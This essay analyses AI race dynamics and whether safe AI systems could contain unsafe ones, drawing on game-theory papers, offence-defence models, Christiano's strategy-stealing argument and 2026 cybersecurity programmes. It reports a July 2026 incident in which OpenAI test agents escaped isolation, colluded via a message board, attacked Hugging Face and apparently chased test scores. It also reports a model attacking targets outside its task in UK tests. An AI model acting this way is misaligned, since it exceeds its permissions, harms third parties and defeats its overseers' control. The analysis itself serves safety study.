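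A special case shows why higher risk favours restraint. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both keep to the safe pace, and that racing carries the same risk of disaster each year. If that risk is above 10%, the firms are better off both keeping to the safe pace. Faster progress in safety and greater patience also make a race less likely, although rapid safety progress alone may not be enough to prevent one.

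The two papers differ mainly in what a developer can do. Tan's players make one irreversible decision about deployment. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other, and a leader that pauses immediately lowers the danger to itself. Their model fits the years of development better, while Tan's may fit the last few weeks before somebody deploys an AGI. Both models have only two players, so neither shows whether adding more would make restraint harder.

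They also help explain why knowledge of rivals can be good or bad. Knowing more about rivals increases the risk in most versions of the 2013 model, where teams choose once and can't react. But Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. Models that developers use internally before announcing them are therefore a practical obstacle to any mutual slowdown.

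### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as race models predict. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose safe or unsafe development in every round.

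A safe choice moved the company forward one step. An unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and also earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100 units. However, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

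The results didn't support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though how much more depended on what both players had done in the previous round.

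The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Each player also faced only a private risk, so nobody could cause a disaster for everyone. Two players who both chose unsafe development earned more in each round than two who both chose safe development.

Most importantly, every race had only two players. If people copy careless rivals and take risks when they are behind, a larger field could make them less careful, because each player would have more rivals to copy and everyone but the leader would be behind. But people facing nine opponents might also give up, or stop paying attention to any one of them. An experiment that compared races of two, five and ten players, with a disaster that wiped out everyone's winnings, would test much more directly whether more rivals make each player less careful.

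### Restraint by one developer and by all of them

If competition makes developers careless, a developer that slows down alone may achieve little. In Gan's model, when one of three developers cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if a rule held all three to the same limit. A milder limit of 10% of computing power lowers the chance to 68% if one developer adopts it and to 52% if all three do.

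In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, when the race is nearly even, rivals respond to one developer's caution by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a developer's value, and by speeding up if it is small. The prize needed to make them slow down grows with the number of developers, so in his model rivals are more likely to speed up in a crowded field.

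A promise to slow down is also hard to keep, because each developer could improve its position by secretly going faster than the common rule allows. Nine developers form 36 pairs that might want to check on each other, while three developers form only three. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that violations are easier to observe when there are few laboratories, but that each agreement still takes resources to establish and verify. More rivals could therefore increase the need for a common rule while making one harder to agree on.

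Tan proposes changing the rewards instead. A developer could put down a deposit before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region entirely, the deposit would have to equal twice the cost of the disaster to each side, which he admits is impossible for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the winner could share its gains. In the example with a loss of 20, guaranteeing the loser 44% of the value of a safe AGI would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both countries together. But the loser would have to trust the winner to pay, and a country that has just achieved AGI might not.

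Gan also finds that open publication could have the same effect as a common rule. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, so none could win the prize by going faster. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, and each would have to weigh the whole danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. The developers would then slow to the pace the common rule would set, without any limit on their research.

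This works only if publication is complete and immediate. A developer that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and one that kept its best ideas private would still have a reason to race. Foreign rivals could also read the results. Gan acknowledges these problems, but his model also leaves out people who aren't racing. Full openness might make each leading developer more careful while greatly increasing the number of people who could cause a catastrophe.

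### What developers did in 2026

The behaviour of real developers fits parts of these models. A company that keeps a promise to pause is at a disadvantage if its rivals aren't bound by one too, so the race models suggest that the four leading American developers would weaken or drop their promises, as they did.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Executives who wanted to slow down but feared losing their position would support such a call, since a limit on everyone would let them slow down without falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may favour common rules out of self-interest for this reason.

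A less flattering explanation draws on critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A limit that slowed everyone down would preserve the leaders' positions, and a costly licence could keep new projects out. It is hard to tell from a public statement which motive a company has, and it may have both.

The first joint commitment to follow did not limit speed. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it asks each company for four things:

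- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team that checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though according to its text, governments might later turn these steps into law. Of the nine leading developers listed earlier, all but the four Chinese ones signed it.

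In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from going faster. It could still make development safer if the audits led companies to put more effort into safety. If every developer raised its safety work from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop would be larger, but developers would respond to the lower danger by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to 4%.

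The model behind that prediction doesn't include auditing. An auditor might find a dangerous flaw and persuade a board to delay a release, which would slow that developer down even though the accord sets no speed limit. Regular meetings between the companies could also help them agree on a speed limit later, although competition law may restrict what they can agree to.

None of these events shows how the number of rivals affects a developer's caution. The companies might have weakened their promises even with only one competitor, as the two-player models predict. They might also have done so for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as investor pressure or a changed view of the danger. Competition has not removed all restraint. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for extra tests while both had close rivals.

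Better evidence would come from following the same developers over time. If a company usually spent eight weeks on safety tests but only four whenever another project caught up with the leading developers, that would suggest the number of rivals affects how careful developers are. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, because models, testing methods and laws would also have changed.

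## Whether safe systems could contain unsafe ones

No matter how careless developers become, an unsafe system leads to catastrophe only if nobody stops it. In the formula 1 − (1 − pq)^N, q is the chance that an unsafe system overcomes every defence. This chance depends on the resources needed to stop an attack, the resources defenders have, and whether they act in time.

### What it costs to stop an attack

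The *offence-defence balance* is the amount of resources a defender needs to stop each unit of resources used in an attack. Suppose unsafe systems control 2% of the world's resources, such as money, machines and computing power, while people and safe systems control the other 98%. If stopping each unit of attack takes 10 units, a complete defence needs 20% of the world's resources, which the defenders have. If it takes 100 units, a complete defence needs 200% and is impossible, even though the defenders have 49 times as much as the attackers.

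If unsafe systems hold a share u of all resources, defence can succeed as long as it takes no more than (1 − u)/u times the resources of the attack. This assumes the defenders use all their resources. The last column of the table shows the limit if people allow only 5% of their resources to go to defence.

| Share held by unsafe systems | Highest affordable ratio, spending everything | Highest affordable ratio, spending 5% |
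|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 50 |
| 1% | 99 | 5 |
| 2% | 49 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.45 |

If one of ten equally powerful systems is unsafe, it holds 10% of the total resources. If the nine safe systems commit only 5% of their resources to defence, they can stop it only if defence takes less than half the resources that attack does. Delay makes containment harder, because an unsafe system that starts with 0.1% of the total and doubles its share every month passes 2% in a little over four months. Safe systems using everything they have could contain it at the start even if defence took 999 times the resources of attack, but once it reaches 2% that limit falls to 49 times.

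### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

A single offense-defense ratio can mislead, because the balance may shift as both sides invest. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border far more than doubles the protection.

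They find a similar pattern in computer security. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which an attacker finds A and a defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker has A(1 − D/N) usable flaws on average. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
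| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, because they mostly find different flaws. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further searching helps the defender. An AI that makes searching cheaper has the same effect as more investment by both sides, so it could make software less secure for a while and much more secure later.

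Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes and may also notice the same flaws. The similarity that makes one AI a poor judge of another could therefore help defenders search their own code for flaws.

The model assumes that nobody writes new flaws into the program and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. Neither is true of real software. The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it may apply to defence against swarms of drones but probably not to missile defence.

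### Copying an unsafe system's strategy

Defenders might be able to keep their share of the world's resources without stopping every attack. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a world where unsafe AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. He starts from an argument by Jessica Taylor that divides the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unsafe AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, and people as a whole should keep 99%.

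For safe systems to contain unsafe ones, the *strategy-stealing assumption* must hold. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unsafe AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence, and they can decide later how to use it. "Stealing" here means copying. If an unsafe system makes money by trading shares, a safe system can trade in the same way and earn the profits for its owner.

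Christiano thinks the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He lists eleven ways it could fail:

| Problem | How people could lose influence | His assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build powerful AI but can't make it safe, so they have no equivalent system | The most important exception |
| Changing values | Later generations want different things | Worries about it much less |
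| Institutions | Companies or bureaucracies pursue aims of their own | A real problem, but less serious than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | An AI can threaten people with disease or damage the ecosystems they need | A real liability, though machines also depend on fragile infrastructure |
| Manipulation | Someone changes what a safe AI does by changing what its owner wants | Could be a huge liability |
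| Unequal persuasion | Simple ideologies spread more easily than complex values | More important than fragility |
| Threats | A minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Some systems take risks that careful people won't | Probably not a big deal |
| Coordination | AIs with clear goals find it easier to combine forces | Probably manageable |
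| Simulations | Influence over simulated civilisations also matters | Strange, with no obvious effect |
| Other spending | People spend most of their resources on things other than the future | Probably modest, but he isn't confident |

To illustrate the last problem, he imagines that the AI owns 1% of the resources and spends all of it on gaining future influence, while people spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI then accounts for 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of that spending.

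After alignment itself, the exceptions that matter most for preventing catastrophe are those about fragility, threats and recklessness. If a system with 1% of the world's resources threatens to release a disease, people can't protect themselves by threatening to release another. Copying helps them compete for money and territory, but it is little use against a rival that can destroy what they are competing for. Christiano points out that a large coalition doesn't have to rely on copying, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad, but this again depends on how hard an attack is to stop.

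In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect his mistakes, so it may lose to an unsafe AI that plans better than any human. Christiano replied that the user could give a broad instruction, such as to gain influence he can use later, instead of choosing each step. This would let the safe AI use its full abilities, but only if people trusted it with that much discretion.

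### Whether people would let a safe system act

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs, and the defenders may lack the resources they need. Byrnes doubts that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

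A safe AGI might warn that a rival company's system is about to attack and ask for permission to shut down the rival's data centre. People who can't check its reasoning can't rule out that the warning is a deception. They may act too late if they wait for clear evidence, but if they routinely approve such requests, an unsafe system can get permission in the same way.

The measures Byrnes thinks might work are extreme:

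- Forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI.
- Relying on a friendly AGI that does not submit to human correction.
- Building an enormous defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe.

He considers all of them unlikely because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous. The first measure could require a pivotal act. An AGI that people couldn't correct wouldn't have to wait for permission, but any mistake in its goals could make it as dangerous as the systems it was meant to stop.

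Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, examine the legal limits on a defensive AI, which an unsafe one can ignore, for example by stealing money to hire helpers. What a defensive AI could do would depend on the kind of organisation that ran it:

- A *security company* can protect its clients' computers but has few rights beyond them.
- A *police force* can act only within its own country and after somebody breaks the law.
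- An *army* can act abroad, at the risk of starting or widening a war.
- A *security service* can act secretly, but discovery carries a similar risk.
- A *sovereign*, meaning an AI that has taken over the functions of a state, can do anything the constitution allows, if the public accepts its authority.

An unsafe AI that gained power through persuasion and legal business deals might never give the police a reason to intervene. Its owner might also want it to take over, or deny that it was dangerous, and so refuse to let anyone shut it down. But lawful defenders can use public money, official communications and help from the authorities. Barten and Martin don't claim that the attacker's freedom always outweighs these advantages.

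The best defence probably has several imperfect layers, so that one layer catches what another misses. If an attack has to get past three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks, it succeeds only 0.1% of the time. But an unsafe system that can take over by winning in any single domain, such as hacking or biology, can choose the one with the weakest defences. If five domains each have three such layers, and the system tries all five, its chance of at least one success is about 0.5%. If one of those domains has only a single layer, the chance rises to about 10%.

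An unsafe system would have to get through every layer of defence protecting a domain, as with Varian's successive city walls, but it would need only one weakly defended domain, as the sea needs only one low dyke to flood the islanders. So even if a few safe systems could make up for careless projects elsewhere, they would still face a weakest-link problem in deciding which domains to defend.

Ben Pace objected in the comments that much of the analysis seemed to be AI-written. Barten confirmed that the team had used AI, but said about half the text involved none and they had edited the rest and stood by it. Herd found the analysis long and vague, but thought its ideas contributed to a neglected subject.

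Herd's main objection was that such defences might work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that could invent strategies far beyond human ability. He expected the defences to provide months or years of extra safety, which might still be crucial. In the long run, he thought only a takeover by someone benevolent or preventing the spread of AGI was likely to work. Barten replied that people disagree about how powerful AI will become and how it might cause a catastrophe. He concluded that planners should prepare both for a world where attack has the advantage and for one where defence does.

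### Software, disease and persuasion

Software is probably the easiest of the three to defend. Once programmers fix a flaw, they can copy the fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. A safe AI can search for flaws before an attacker does, and could eventually check new code before anyone uses it.

Defence against an engineered disease takes much longer because it involves people's bodies and physical goods. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19, and the first large Western vaccination programmes began that December. AI might shorten the design stage, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. If cases double every week, 100 infections become more than 100,000 in ten weeks. An unsafe AI can't catch the disease, although it might depend on people who can. Barten and Martin judge that biology currently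 strongly favours attack, but they call their assessments speculative.

Better surveillance, stockpiles of protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could improve these odds. These defences are most useful if they are ready before an attack, so safe developers can't wait until they detect an unsafe system to start preparing them.

Persuasion is harder to classify, because nobody can fix human judgement once and copy the fix to everyone. Christiano notes that people could protect themselves by avoiding unfiltered contact with others, but many would find that a great sacrifice. Safe AIs could also warn people and offer better arguments, though this may not be enough if false or simple ideas spread more easily.

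AI can already help against some forms of deception. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. But checking a caller's identity is much easier than deciding whether a sincere-sounding argument is manipulative.

Success in one domain is therefore weak evidence that defenders will succeed in others. Most of the measured evidence from 2026 comes from software, where defenders have unusually good prospects.

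### Giving defenders the best models first

A developer with a strong hacking model can give defenders access before attackers have anything similar. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing by giving about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

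Anthropic reported that after a month, the first partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, sent the counts for 22 May to a security mailing list. On its own dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November:

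| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Remaining reports | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the number still unfixed tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 new reports and fixed about three flaws a day. At that rate, clearing the remaining reports would take nearly four years, even if no more arrived.

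This probably overstates the danger. Anthropic misses some fixes, maintainers may not consider every flaw worth fixing, and more than 3,000 of the reports went out without an independent check, so some may be mistaken. But outside firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, so most of the flaws are probably real. A published fix also protects only the users who install it.

Fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write fixes. Companies can fix their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used another model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. OpenAI reported in June that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its security tool as fixed. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the open-source counts, because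 the findings may differ in severity and the companies don't have to coordinate with volunteers.

Applying the 12% figure to Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows why slow fixing matters. If both sides find 90 of 100 flaws and the defender fixes all those it finds, the attacker has nine usable flaws on average. If the defender fixes only 12% of them, the attacker has about 80. With so few fixes, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker.

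In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has since published coded records of its findings, which outsiders can compare with the details it releases later. This makes the records harder to change afterwards, but outsiders still can't examine most of the findings. If Schneier is right about other models, the defenders' head start is smaller than Anthropic suggests.

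In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and the lag of open-weight models suggests that public equivalents could follow within months. Early access can help protect the most important software before then, but if flaws are fixed at the pace recorded in November, many known ones would remain when attackers obtained similar models. Even if a safe AI knew how to fix them all, it might have no right to change other people's software.

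OpenAI has used a similar approach. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model, responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol available through the lower level, Daybreak Blue, responded to only 2%. Much of this work is equally useful to attackers, so a developer that restricts it also holds back defenders it hasn't approved.

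OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) promised advanced access to GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers first, then for more defenders. OpenAI had concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. The announcement came before the model's release, so it doesn't include a count of flaws that outside defenders had fixed with it. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found two unknown flaws, which the company was reporting to the software's maintainers.

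Models' attack skills have meanwhile improved quickly. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed the 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. These results show that models can carry out long attacks in a simulation, but they don't measure how well a defender with an equally capable model could detect and stop such attacks.

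### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some evidence about detection. AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the attack from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

OpenAI identified its own systems as the likely source of the attack nine days after it began and four days after the victim announced it. By then the attack had been over for a week, so OpenAI's response can't have ended it.

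METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Axios, two OpenAI employees told a security conference that the agents had created a message board to share information about flaws. Drexler expects collusion to be easiest among similar systems that can communicate freely, which is close to the situation here. Having many agents did not prevent the attack, because it could go ahead without the 500 or so that stayed out.

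Later tests led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had an effective defence but wasn't using it where it was needed. It paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It also built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

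The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result in simulations with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was the safer model in OpenAI's test, so neither test can show how often it would exceed its limits in general.

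The July attack is only limited evidence about AGI. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored. They had no apparent plan to take over the world or survive a long campaign against them. An AGI with such a plan might hide its actions and attack only when it expected to win, so people could take much longer than nine days to find it. But future defenders may also have much better monitoring, and OpenAI could have prevented this attack with existing safeguards.

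How much a nine-day delay matters depends on how fast the unsafe system is gaining power. If its resources double every month, they grow by about 23% in that time, and the defenders' position barely changes. If they double every day, they grow 512-fold, and a system that began with 1% of the defenders' resources ends up with about five times as much as the defenders.
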